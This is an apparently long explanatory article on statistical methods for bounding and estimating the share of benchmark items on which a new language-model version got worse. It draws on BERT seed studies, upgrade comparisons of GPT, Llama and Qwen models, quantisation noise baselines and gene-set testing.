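### Fifty BERT models of each size

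Zhong and colleagues developed such a bound in 2021 to test whether larger language models are better at every item or only on average. They pretrained five sizes of BERT, from Mini to Large, ten times each with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, giving 50 models per size and task. Pretraining took about 3,840 hours on eight-core Google processors. The models are very small by today's standards, so the method now matters more than the results.

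Here the smaller model size corresponds to the old version and the larger size to the new one. A trial is one trained model's answer to an item, so the item's pass probability is an average over training runs.

Comparing one model of each size would have been misleading. A single BERT-Large was worse than a single BERT-Base on 4.5% of the items in MNLI, the sentence-inference test described earlier, but the 8% disagreement between fine-tuning seeds could account for much of that. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured the noise with a baseline made from the same runs:

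1. For each item, subtract the smaller models' success rate from the larger models' success rate.
2. Choose a threshold t, such as −0.4, and find the share of items with a difference of t or lower. This is the observed tail.
3. Divide all the runs into two mixed groups, each containing half of the smaller models and half of the larger ones. Calculate the same share for the difference between these groups. This is the baseline tail.
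4. Subtract the baseline tail from the observed tail.

The two mixed groups have the same make-up, so they differ only by chance. The theorem is that, for any threshold fixed in advance,

true share of worsened items ≥ expected value of (observed tail − baseline tail)

### Why correlation between items does no harm

The proof considers one item at a time. The table shows three invented items with ten runs per version and a threshold of −0.4.

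| Pass probability, old to new | Chance of being in the observed tail | Chance of being in the baseline tail | Average contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

A worsened item contributes at most 1, because the contribution is a difference between two probabilities. An unchanged item contributes zero on average. An improved item contributes zero or less, because mixing the groups replaces some of the better runs on one side with worse ones, which makes a large apparent fall more likely. The expected gap is the sum of these contributions, so it can't exceed the number of worsened items.

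The theorem holds however the items are related, because the argument only adds up each item's expected value. The runs must be independent, though, because the probabilities in the table assume that one run's answer to an item doesn't affect another's.

Floor and ceiling items don't distort the lower bound either, because they never enter the tails. In other estimates, these items produce a pile-up of p-values that distorts the result.

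### A guarantee about the average

The theorem concerns the expected gap, but an evaluator sees only one actual gap. If 10,000 items are independent and about 4% of them are in the observed tail, the standard deviation of that percentage is about 0.2 percentage points. Shared noise can make the error far larger. In the 6,000-item evaluation, with a correlation of 0.05 between all pairs, the number of unchanged items below −2 had a standard deviation of 69. The baseline count from one split has a similar error, so the gap between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 98, compared with 16 for independent items. One comparison could easily suggest 100 regressions that never happened. Averaging the baseline over many splits helps, but can't reduce the gap's standard deviation below about 69.

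This was probably a minor problem for the BERT models, whose accuracy varied between runs about as much as it would if the items were independent. It could be serious in an evaluation where every run has its own prompt or server conditions.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the data also raises the bound, because the largest of several noisy gaps tends to be too large. Zhong and colleagues estimated this bias by choosing the threshold on one resampled set of runs and applying it to another. They reported that it was at most about 10% of the bound, although their table includes a value of 15% for Base against Large. The bias was 9.7% for Mini against Large on MNLI. An evaluator can avoid it by fixing the threshold in advance or choosing it on separate runs.

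### How many items BERT-Large got worse at

BERT-Large was about 10 points more accurate than BERT-Mini on MNLI but did worse on at least about 4% of the items. At a threshold of −0.4, the observed tail held 4.22% of the items and the baseline tail held 0.35%, and the difference of 3.87 percentage points is the lower bound. Correcting for the choice of threshold would lower the bound to about 3.5%. On 0.48% of the items, every run of Mini was right and every run of Large was wrong. Across the three tasks, the lower bounds for Large against Mini ranged from about 1% to 4%.

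An earlier step in the analysis gave 6% by treating all 50 models of each size as independent, even though they were fine-tuned from shared pretrained models, five from each. Zhong and colleagues give an example of how this could mislead. Suppose pretraining the smaller model produces a perfect model 10% of the time and a useless one otherwise, while the larger model is right 20% of the time whatever the pretraining seed. The larger model is better on average, but with two pretraining seeds there is a 1% chance that both small models are perfect, and accuracy on the item then appears to fall by 0.8 from the smaller model to the larger. The baseline misses this kind of error because its mixed groups can never differ by more than 0.5.

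They got the 4% by combining the five fine-tuned models from each pretraining seed into one prediction, which left ten independent runs per model size. The lower figure doesn't prove that 6% was too high, because fewer runs generally give a weaker bound. They thought the shared pretraining made little difference, since fine-tuning caused two to eight times as much variance as pretraining. Five trials under each of ten prompt wordings have the same structure, so an evaluator whose claim covers other wordings should count ten runs, not 50.

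Zhong and colleagues also calculated a lower bound by multiplying 1 − q by the share of items that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags. They chose q to maximize this bound.

| Comparison on MNLI | Method | 2 seeds | 6 seeds | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini to Large | Mixed baseline | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Mini to Large | Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Base to Large | Mixed baseline | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
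| Base to Large | Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With two seeds per size, the smallest possible one-sided p-value from Fisher's test is 1/6, so Benjamini-Hochberg has little power. The mixed baseline does not require identifying any particular item.

Some of the worsened items had faulty labels, so the larger model may have learned the right answer and been marked wrong. One of the researchers relabelled a sample of about 100 items per task without knowing which had worsened. On MNLI, 9% of the worsened items had wrong labels, compared with 5% of the others, and another 17% had debatable labels, compared with 5%. But 66% of the worsened items had correct labels, so label errors can't explain most of the decline. The worsened items in the sample had all fallen by at least 0.9, and label errors may be more or less common among items that fell by less. The researchers found no obvious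 pattern in the correctly labelled items that Large got wrong.

### Bounds with a stated confidence

For someone judging a single upgrade, a bound that holds in 95% of comparisons is more useful than one that holds on average. Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses*, developed a 95% bound for an astronomical survey that monitors thousands of stars for brief dips in brightness caused by small objects beyond Neptune passing in front of them. The astronomers expected to run about 10¹¹ tests a year and wanted to know how many dips were real rather than which ones.

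Let F(t) be the share of p-values at or below t, out of n. The lower bound on the share of changed cases is the largest value, over all t, of

(F(t) − t − β√(t(1 − t))) / (1 − t)

If nothing had changed, on average a share t of the p-values should be at or below t. The term with β is a safety margin, large enough that null cases alone have only a 5% chance of exceeding it anywhere in the range of t. Because the margin covers every t at once, choosing the best t adds no bias. Dividing by 1 − t corrects for subtracting t as if all n cases were null.

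In the 6,000-item evaluation with one-sided p-values, the best t is about 0.055. About 590 items have p-values that low, compared with 329 expected by chance, and the margin is about 58 items. The lower bound is therefore (590 − 329 − 58)/0.945, or about 215 of the 360 regressed items. This is well below the estimates of 339 to 359, but it holds with 95% confidence and exceeds the 126 regressions that an evaluator could report individually.

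The method requires the p-values to be independent and, for unchanged items, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Few trials per item make the p-values of unchanged items too large, which only makes the bound more conservative. Correlation between items is a more serious problem because it can cause false alarms. If all 6,000 items were unchanged and every pair had a correlation of 0.05, the method would report regressions in roughly 40% of comparisons instead of 5%.

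The margin has to grow with the correlation. In *Estimating The Proportion of Signal Variables Under Arbitrary Covariance Dependence*, Jeng (2021) calculated the margin for a closely related bound with 2,000 variables. It was nearly nine times as large when all pairs had a correlation of 0.5 as when correlations were few and scattered. Jeng also designed a bound that adapts to the correlation and compared it with two methods built for independent data. On 4,088 bacterial genes that might affect vitamin B2 production, the adaptive bound was 261, and the other two methods gave 1,053 and 1,530. In simulations with the same correlations, those two methods gave answers that were far too high.

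### Letting the runs supply the margin

Evaluators seldom know the correlations, but they can use repeated runs to set the margin. In *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses for multiple testing*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann shuffle the labels of whole runs, as in the permutation null described earlier, and count the small p-values after each shuffle. They then find a curve that the counts stay below at every threshold in 95% of the shuffles. The bound is the largest amount by which the real count exceeds this curve. It holds under any dependence between items, provided the runs are independent and the unchanged items, taken together, behave the same under both versions.

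They compared the bound with Storey's estimate in simulations of 1,000 tests in which neighbouring tests were strongly correlated:

| True number of changed cases | Lower bound: average (standard deviation) | Storey's estimate: average (standard deviation) | How often Storey's estimate was too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 96 (136) | 48% |
| 100 | 72 (10) | 152 (169) | 48% |
| 500 | 428 (22) | 510 (109) | 54% |

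The bound was too high in at most 3% of simulations. It also had a lower root-mean-square error than the estimate in all three settings. But with independent tests and 500 changed cases, the estimate had the lower error, 23 compared with 66 for the bound.

On real data, the bound showed with 95% confidence that at least 355 of 5,408 genes were associated with the outcome of breast cancer. A method that limits the chance of even one false alarm identified only three.

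Allowing for correlation lowers the bound more when the items share more noise. With a correlation of 0.05 between all pairs, the bound for the 6,000-item evaluation would be roughly 120 regressed items instead of 215. Evaluators should report the bound alongside an estimate, because a low bound, even zero, is not evidence that an upgrade is safe.

*Permutation-based simultaneous confidence bounds for the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, Solari and Goeman, 2018) extended the approach to lists of reported cases and fixed a gap in the proof of an earlier method. Its bounds hold for all cutoffs at once, so an evaluator can choose the cutoff after seeing the results. *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data* (2026) describes bounds that cover any selected set of cases, such as all the chemistry questions.

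Their proof requires a set of relabellings in which applying any two in succession gives a relabelling that is also in the set. For the eight paired runs described earlier, that means using all 256 ways of swapping labels within pairs, not just the 70 that swap exactly half. Reaching 95% confidence takes at least three unpaired runs per version, which give 20 relabellings, just enough for that level. Two runs per version give six relabellings and allow at most 83% confidence, and one run per version gives two relabellings and allows at most 50%.

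### When each version is one trained model

Whether an evaluator has enough runs depends on the claim. A customer comparing two released models can repeat the evaluation as often as the budget allows. Xu and Wu ran 50 such repeats per item, and a bound based on them would apply to the particular models they tested.

A developer judging a training recipe needs several models from each recipe. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT models trained with different seeds for this purpose. With only one model per recipe, the developer can't form Zhong and colleagues' mixed groups, and calling the same two models more times doesn't help. If the developer has several models from the new recipe but only one old model, Sellam and colleagues suggest treating the old one as a fixed baseline. The conclusion then applies to that old model and not to its recipe.

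Training runs can differ greatly on individual items. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but their agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Limited computing power restricted the study to models of at most 410 million parameters, and two of the ten runs at that size were unstable outliers.

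Repeating the full training of a leading model even three times would be extremely expensive. Repeating only the last stage is cheaper, and for BERT that stage caused most of the variation between runs. The resulting bound would account for chance variation from the last stage but not from the pretraining, which all the runs share.

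## What studies of model upgrades have measured

Across studies of real upgrades, a new version often gets worse at some items while its average score rises. The figures are hard to compare because most studies count changes in a single answer per item, while a few run each item several times and list the statistically significant changes. None appears to have used a two-groups model to estimate the total number of items that got worse.

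### Three GPT models with 50 trials per item

Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and the 300 prompts of IFBench. They counted an item as reliably changed if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant under Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%.

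| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items improved | Items regressed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
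| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

The average rose in six of the nine comparisons, and in those six between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items regressed. The percentages would probably be lower on a test like MMLU-Pro, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many items that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

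Over the three tests, 56 items regressed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 77 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but a direct comparison of GPT-5.4 with Sol shows only 69 regressions. The second upgrade evidently reversed or offset many of the changes in the first. A customer who skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen about half as many regressions as one who took both upgrades.

The list leaves out many real losses. For SuperGPQA and the first upgrade, the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff is a p-value of 0.0068. To meet it, an item with 50 correct answers out of 50 had to drop to 42, and an item with 33 had to drop to 18. An item whose pass probability fell from 0.80 to 0.56 would make the list only about 37% of the time. The 20-point minimum matters much less, since lowering it to 10 points raises the number of regressions across all nine comparisons only from 202 to 211.

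An unlisted item is "inconclusive" if the 95% confidence interval for its change extends beyond 20 points in either direction. There were 375 such results, nearly twice the number of reliable regressions. An inconclusive result is weak evidence of a regression, because even an unchanged item with a pass probability of 0.5 would be inconclusive about 90% of the time. With 50 trials, its interval is about 20 points on each side. The remaining items, which Xu and Wu call "practically equivalent", can include small regressions, such as a fall from 1 to 0.92. The number of regressed items in either category is therefore unknown.

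In the single-trial comparison described at the start, some of the 54 correct-to-incorrect flips on inconclusive items may have been real regressions too small for 50 trials to confirm.

On IFBench, the number of regressions depends heavily on how strictly the grader treats formatting. The loss from GPT-5.5 to Sol almost disappeared under loose scoring. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the strict score fell by 2.0 points but the loose score rose by about 0.7, so whether the upgrade is an improvement depends on how strict a customer's formatting requirements are. All the regressions in the table come from strict scoring. Xu and Wu report loose scores only as averages, but anyone could count the regressions under loose scoring from their released responses.

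*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes similar formatting problems in a small manual test of Anthropic's Claude models, such as Opus 4.5 wrapping its output in extra metadata. In the same test, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the service had silently changed, but a single failure could easily be random variation.

### Why the permutation null was zero

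To check their results against chance, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 answers from two models, then shuffled the version labels and reran the classification 1,000 times. In every comparison, the 95th percentile of the share of "changed" items across the shuffles was 0.0%. They concluded that all the changes in their table exceed the noise.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure practically guarantees this result. When no item has changed, every reported item is a false alarm, so the share of false alarms is 100% whenever the procedure reports anything. To keep the average share below 5%, it has to report nothing in at least 95% of the shuffles, which makes the 95th percentile zero however noisy the models are.

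Shuffling within items can't reveal correlated errors, such as those from a disturbance while one model was being tested. Over the three models, the average score on the five Omni-MATH problems with a difficulty rating of 9.5 went from 37.2% to 60.4%, then to 39.2%. Real changes could produce this pattern, but so could a temporary disturbance during the tests of GPT-5.5.

Another possibility is that the model itself changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, in the middle of Xu and Wu's study, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept the July version. If the model they were querying also changed, their results for Sol could mix two versions. The model identifiers and timestamps in their archive may help settle this.

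A disturbance probably doesn't explain most of the list, because it would have to move individual items by at least 20 points, and the averages moved in different directions on different tests. A small disturbance would distort an estimate of the total more, because that estimate depends on many small differences.

### Llama and Qwen with ten trials per item

In Cacioli's comparisons, the average MMLU-Pro score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Cacioli classified items with the *reliable change index*, using the shared standard error criticised earlier. Clinical psychologists use this index to judge whether a patient has really improved.

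| Pair | Items improved | Items regressed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all 2,000 items | 220 | 206 | 426 |
| Llama, without floor and ceiling items | 321 | 270 | 591 |
| Qwen, with or without those items | 306 | 254 | 560 |

The two Llama totals can't both be right, because removing items that did not change cannot increase the number that did. The smaller total may count only changes of at least three correct answers in ten trials, while the larger one also includes changes of two, as the published standard error implies. The breakdown by difficulty supports this explanation, because none of the 454 items that Llama 3 got right at most twice counts as regressed, although some presumably fell from two correct answers to none.

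The test against chance has a different problem. Cacioli shuffled version labels in blocks and reported that the 95th percentile of the number of improved items was 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen, and the same for regressed items. If a block is all ten of an item's answers from one version, swapping an item's two blocks turns a gain into an equal loss and leaves the total number of changed items the same. The number of improved items then behaves like the number of heads in 426 tosses of a fair coin for Llama and 560 for Qwen, which have 95th percentiles of about 230 and 299.

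These figures match the published ones almost exactly, which suggests that the test checks whether gains outnumber losses rather than whether the changes exceed the noise. The released code should show whether this inference is right.

If it is, the conclusions need to change. Cacioli says that Llama's 321 improvements and 270 regressions both exceed the threshold of 229. But in a fixed set of changed items, more improvements mean fewer regressions, so the two counts can't both be unusually high. Both exceed the threshold only because the counts come from the set of 591 and the threshold from the set of 426. For Qwen, Cacioli describes the 254 regressions as within what shuffling could produce. That would mean only that regressions were not unusually common compared with improvements, and most of the 254 could still be real.

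The published effect sizes provide a better check. About 301 Llama items moved by at least 4 in 10. An unchanged item does this at most 11.5% of the time, so chance can account for at most about 110 of the 952 items that were not at floor or ceiling. This suggests that at least about 190 items, roughly 10% of the test, really changed, for better or worse. The same calculation for Qwen gives at least about 400 items, or roughly 20%.

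### Business workflows with five trials each

Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluations, published *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* in July 2026. It tested models as agents on 711 business workflows, five times each. An agent passed only if it left the database in exactly the right final state. Two variants of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, did worse than GPT-5.5. At medium reasoning effort, Sol's average score was 3.7 points lower and Terra's was 8.7 points lower. The upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had raised the average score by 3.0 points.

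Toloka reviewed all 153 workflows with strong flips. Where GPT-5.5 had been reliable and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures involved either surplus actions, such as creating a duplicate ticket, or writing a wrong value. Some strong flips may be noise. A workflow with a pass probability of 0.5 under both versions has a 3.5% chance of passing at least four of five trials with the old version and at most one of five with the new. If all 711 workflows had that pass probability, about 25 would flip that way in each comparison.

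Many of the workflows share a template, but this barely affected the uncertainty in the average. The 95% interval for Sol's loss at medium effort was 1.8 to 5.7 points when Toloka resampled individual workflows, and 1.9 to 5.6 when it resampled 86 families of related workflows.

Differences between testing periods are a greater concern. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and says it cannot rule out hidden changes in how OpenAI served the models. However, it found that all 11 other upgrades within a model family improved on the same workflows.

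Toloka also related losses to difficulty in a sounder way, judging difficulty by the scores of four model configurations outside the comparison. Sol's average loss at medium effort was close to zero on the hardest fifth of the workflows, 1.3 points on the easiest fifth, and up to 7.9 points on the fifths in between.

Cacioli instead grouped items by the old version's scores, and found that the reliable changes were all improvements among low-scoring items and mostly declines among high-scoring ones. This pattern is partly inevitable, because an item with no correct answers can't score lower, and an item that scored high partly by luck will tend to score lower next time.

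### Negative flips in single answers

Most other upgrade studies count correct-to-incorrect flips, or *negative flips*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict them in upgrades of small open models, using one greedy answer per item. In each upgrade, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved on the programming test HumanEval. Low confidence in the old version's answers predicted some of the flips, but it worked less well on harder tasks. No other signal worked best for every upgrade.

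Sheng and Lu treat greedy answers as reproducible, but the rounding errors described earlier may have caused some of these flips. Comparing greedy answers can also miss large changes in probability that leave the most likely answer the same.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) counted negative flips in models that judge how well a passage answers a search query. They report a regression rate of 6.7% with one prompt when Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, although the share of judgements that exactly matched human ones rose from about 23% to 36% on one dataset and from 24% to 41% on another.

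The choice of prompt can reverse the apparent effect of an upgrade. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement on the first dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a prompt that asks directly for a grade, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a method that grades each passage against a list of questions. The first result implies that at least 20% of the judgements regressed under that prompt, but it is weak evidence about the new model in general.

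Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times to check for noise, and the average agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual judgements could still flip often between runs if the gains and losses roughly cancel.

### Forgetting after further training

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied what models lose in *post-training*, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. They compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. Models forgot more about culture than about most other areas. Some apparent forgetting was due to the format of the answer. For example, a model specialised in programming answered a question about presidents with code.

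They also tried to subtract lucky guesses. If a test has m answer options and the two versions have accuracies a_old and a_new, the expected share of items that go from a lucky correct guess to a wrong answer is

(1 − a_old)/(m − 1) × (1 − a_new)

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the correction is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 2%. This would reduce raw forgetting from 10% to 8%, although the paper's worked example gives about 6%.

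The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options, so it misses most of the noise from random sampling. Suppose two identical versions always get half the items right, always get a tenth wrong and have a pass probability of 0.5 on the rest. Both are 70% accurate. Comparing one answer per item from each version will show losses on 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% of the items, but the correction removes only 3%, and the other 7% would look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, which could have inflated their estimates. They also assumed that the two versions guess independently. If both versions tend to make the same guess, the formula subtracts too much and the estimates could be too low.

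### Flips after compression

Compression studies have a clearer baseline because researchers can rerun the original model under different conditions. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, quantised (lower-precision) variants of the 8-billion-parameter Llama flipped on 4% to 13% of the questions, compared with 1.3% to 2.8% for the harmless changes. The variant mentioned earlier that had 1,095 losses had almost the same average score as the original. Switching hardware produced only about 330 losses, which suggests that compression caused more than 700 of the variant's losses, although the hardware switch is only one example of harmless variation.

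Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this baseline in more detail. They used two Cloudflare models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, that choose one answer from a fixed set. They counted how often the answer changed on 2,400 questions.

| What changed | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp software | 0 | 0 |
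| Restart, vLLM software, uncompressed model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM software, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Switch from the reference software to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Compression to 8 bits, llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| Compression to 4 bits, llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |

Restarting the llama.cpp server changed neither the answers nor the calculated probabilities. One answer per item is therefore enough to identify every item on which compression changed the answer, though only for that exact prompt and software. Switching to the 8-bit model changed about as many answers as restarting the 4-bit model in vLLM, so an evaluator who ignored the choice of software could mistake one effect for the other.

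A single restart was not enough to measure the baseline in vLLM. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started a third copy of the larger 4-bit model, between 4 and 22 answers changed, depending on which two copies they compared.

After 4-bit compression, the larger model answered six fewer questions correctly on the full set of 31,275, as 436 answers went from right to wrong and about 430 went from wrong to right. The software also changed between the two runs. Judging by the 2,400 questions, the software change might explain about a fifth of the changed answers, which would leave roughly 350 losses due to compression.

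### Data that would allow a two-groups estimate

Two recent papers come close to a two-groups estimate. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) calculates the chance that each item's pass probability rose between two models, assuming beforehand that every pass probability is equally likely. An item with equal scores gets a 50% chance, because the method does not allow for items that stayed exactly the same. Adding up the chances of a fall would therefore count about half of the unchanged items as regressed, which would add about 2,700 false regressions in the 6,000-item evaluation. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of curves to the distribution of pass probabilities using only a few trials per item, but it does not compare versions.

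The obstacle is no longer a lack of data, since several studies have released item-level results or promised to:

| Data | Items | Trials per item and version | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu | 900 | 50 | Good, and timestamps allow some checks for drift |
| Cacioli | 2,000 | 10 | Usable with corrections for coarse scores |
| Blagojevich and Sunderland | 31,275 | 1, plus restarts for 2,400 items | Good for measuring flips caused by software, but not sampling noise |
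| Harmon and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | 1 | Too few trials |

Most public collections resemble the last row. Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* page, for instance, gives one pass or fail result for each of 21 models on each of 102 software-optimisation tasks.

An analyst could start with Xu and Wu's 135,000 responses. Xu and Wu randomised the order of the calls within each model's testing period, so splitting each item's 50 trials into the earliest 25 and the latest 25 gives a same-model comparison for each of the three models. A histogram much wider than N(0, 1) would point to drift or repeated trials. This check can't detect a disturbance that lasted for a model's whole testing period. Detecting one would require new runs that alternate between versions, and OpenAI would have to keep the old models available.

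The analyst could then calculate z-values from mid-p-values and fit the model separately to each test, since the share of unchanged items probably differs between tests. With 900 items, the estimate would be fairly rough. Its standard deviation would be about 20 regressed items, scaled down from the earlier 52 for 6,000 independent items, so a 95% interval would extend about 40 items on each side. That is still precise enough to show whether the 56 to 77 regressions listed for each upgrade are most of the total or only a small part.

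## From regressed items to regressed capabilities

Many regressed items may come from a single change in the new version. Suppose a grader reads only the last line of each response, and the new version no longer puts its answer there. If 40 items regress for this reason, the count of 40 is correct, but developers have only one thing to fix. A test with twice as many such items would give a count of about 80 for the same upgrade. The drop that Xu and Wu measured on IFBench may be an example, since it nearly vanished under loose scoring.

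### How the mix of items sets the count

A model's bias towards particular answers can have the same effect. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models' results on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They mapped the items, placing two close together if the same models did unexpectedly well or badly on both. Neighbouring items often had the same correct answer. In one navigation task, the correct answer was "No" for 145 items and "Yes" for 105. An upgrade that made a model readier to say "Yes" could therefore cause up to 145 regressions on this task, and one that made it readier to say "No" could cause up to 105.

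Two models can have similar average accuracy even if they favor different answer letters. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, two variants of a small Mistral model got 109 and 113 of the 250 items right. One was about 30 points better on items where A was correct, and the other was about 35 points better where C was correct. Some of these differences depend on the scoring method. In a separate experiment on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues found that items with the same correct answer grouped together more strongly when they scored the option's letter instead of its text.

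Faulty answer keys can also make one change in a model look like many regressions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that benchmark makers often copy wrong answers from older datasets, sometimes into many variants of one question. A new version that learns the right answer will then appear to regress on every variant.

Brain-imaging researchers face a similar problem. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and one active region covers many of them. Halving the width of the voxels gives eight times as many without adding any brain activity. *Topological FDR for neuroimaging* therefore controls the share of false discoveries among connected regions instead of among voxels. Evaluation items have no natural spatial layout, so the evaluator has to group them by passage, template, answer format or skill.

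Reporting the share of regressed items in each group makes the result less dependent on the evaluation's mix of items. Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 items has 50 that ask for a table, and the new version regressed on 40 of those and on 5 of the other 950. Overall, 4.5% of the items regressed. A customer who asks for tables in 20% of requests should expect regressions on about 16% of requests (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 0.5%), if the items are typical of those requests.

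### Shared noise and shared changes

If 40 related items all have negative z-values, the new model may have become worse at something they all test, which is what the evaluator is trying to find. The items may also have been affected by the same noise, such as a bad run, which would make the count of regressed items wrong. The z-values from one comparison are often not enough to tell which happened.

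Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, describes a study that compared the brains of six dyslexic and six other children at 15,443 locations. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure reported 198 locations, most of them in one band of the brain where nearly all the z-values were shifted upwards. Efron could not tell whether the scanner had a bias there or the children really differed throughout the band. In either case, he argued, the locations with the largest z-values in the band deserved no special attention. When he analysed the band's 1,956 locations separately, with an empirical null centred on 0.65, none was significant.

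Evaluators can repeat the comparison on other days and with other wordings, as described earlier. A loss of skill should recur each time.

### Testing a group as a whole

A group test can detect a loss too small to detect on any single item. Suppose 40 items with pass probabilities near 0.5 each lose 10 percentage points. With 50 trials per version, each item's z-value is typically only −1. If the items' noise is independent, the average of the 40 z-values has a standard error of 1/√40 = 0.16, so an average of −1 is more than six standard errors below zero. Shared noise weakens this evidence. With a correlation of 0.05 between the items, the standard error rises to 0.27 and the average is 3.7 standard errors below zero.

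The earlier 15-gene example shows how much the choice of test matters. Efron took it from a study of 10,100 genes in 50 cell lines, 33 of which had a mutation in the tumour-suppressing gene p53. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure identified only one gene. The 15 genes, involved in killer T cell development, had an average z-value of 0.842, and only one of 500 random sets of 15 genes had a higher average. Comparing the 15 genes with random sets answers a different question from shuffling the labels of whole cell lines.

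| | Random sets | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Question about genes | Do these 15 differ more than 15 genes picked at random? | Do these 15 differ at all between normal and mutated cells? |
| Question about items | Did these items lose more than items picked at random from the evaluation? | Did these items get worse at all? |
| p-value for the 15 genes | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Main weakness | Ignores noise that the group shares | Can flag every group when the whole evaluation has shifted |

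The p-values differ mainly because only the shuffling preserves the correlation among the 15 genes. An average correlation of about 0.2 would be enough to explain the gap.

Shuffling labels has its own problem, as Efron and Tibshirani (2007) showed with the breast cancer (BRCA) data in *On testing the significance of sets of genes*. They drew 129 random sets of 25 genes and tested the average size of the z-values in each. Label shuffling with a 10% FDR flagged 113 of the sets, although nothing distinguished them from the rest of the genes. Some of these flags may be right, because if a third of the genes really differed, as some estimates suggest, nearly every random set would contain several of them. But such flags would not help a biologist choose which set to study.

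In one of their simulations, half the genes in each of 50 sets were higher in the treated group. All 50 sets looked significant when compared with shuffled labels, but none stood out when compared with random sets of genes. If an upgrade made a model slightly worse at everything, a developer would need to know both that every subject got worse, which label shuffling would reveal, and that none declined more than the others, which comparison with random sets would reveal.

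Efron and Tibshirani propose *restandardisation*, which combines the two tests. It shuffles the labels, then rescales the shuffled group scores to match the mean and spread of all the genes' real scores. In the BRCA data, the real gene scores had a mean of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.82. After shuffling, the mean was 0.82 and the standard deviation was 0.60. A shuffled group average of 1.00 therefore becomes 1.17 + (0.82/0.60) × (1.00 − 0.82) = 1.42. Restandardisation keeps the correlation within the group but, like an empirical null, removes any shift common to the whole evaluation.

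Geneticists call a test *self-contained* if it checks whether a gene set changed at all, and *competitive* if it compares the set with the other genes. *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis* ran both kinds on many datasets. Two self-contained methods frequently flagged every gene set, while four competitive methods, including Efron and Tibshirani's, frequently flagged none.

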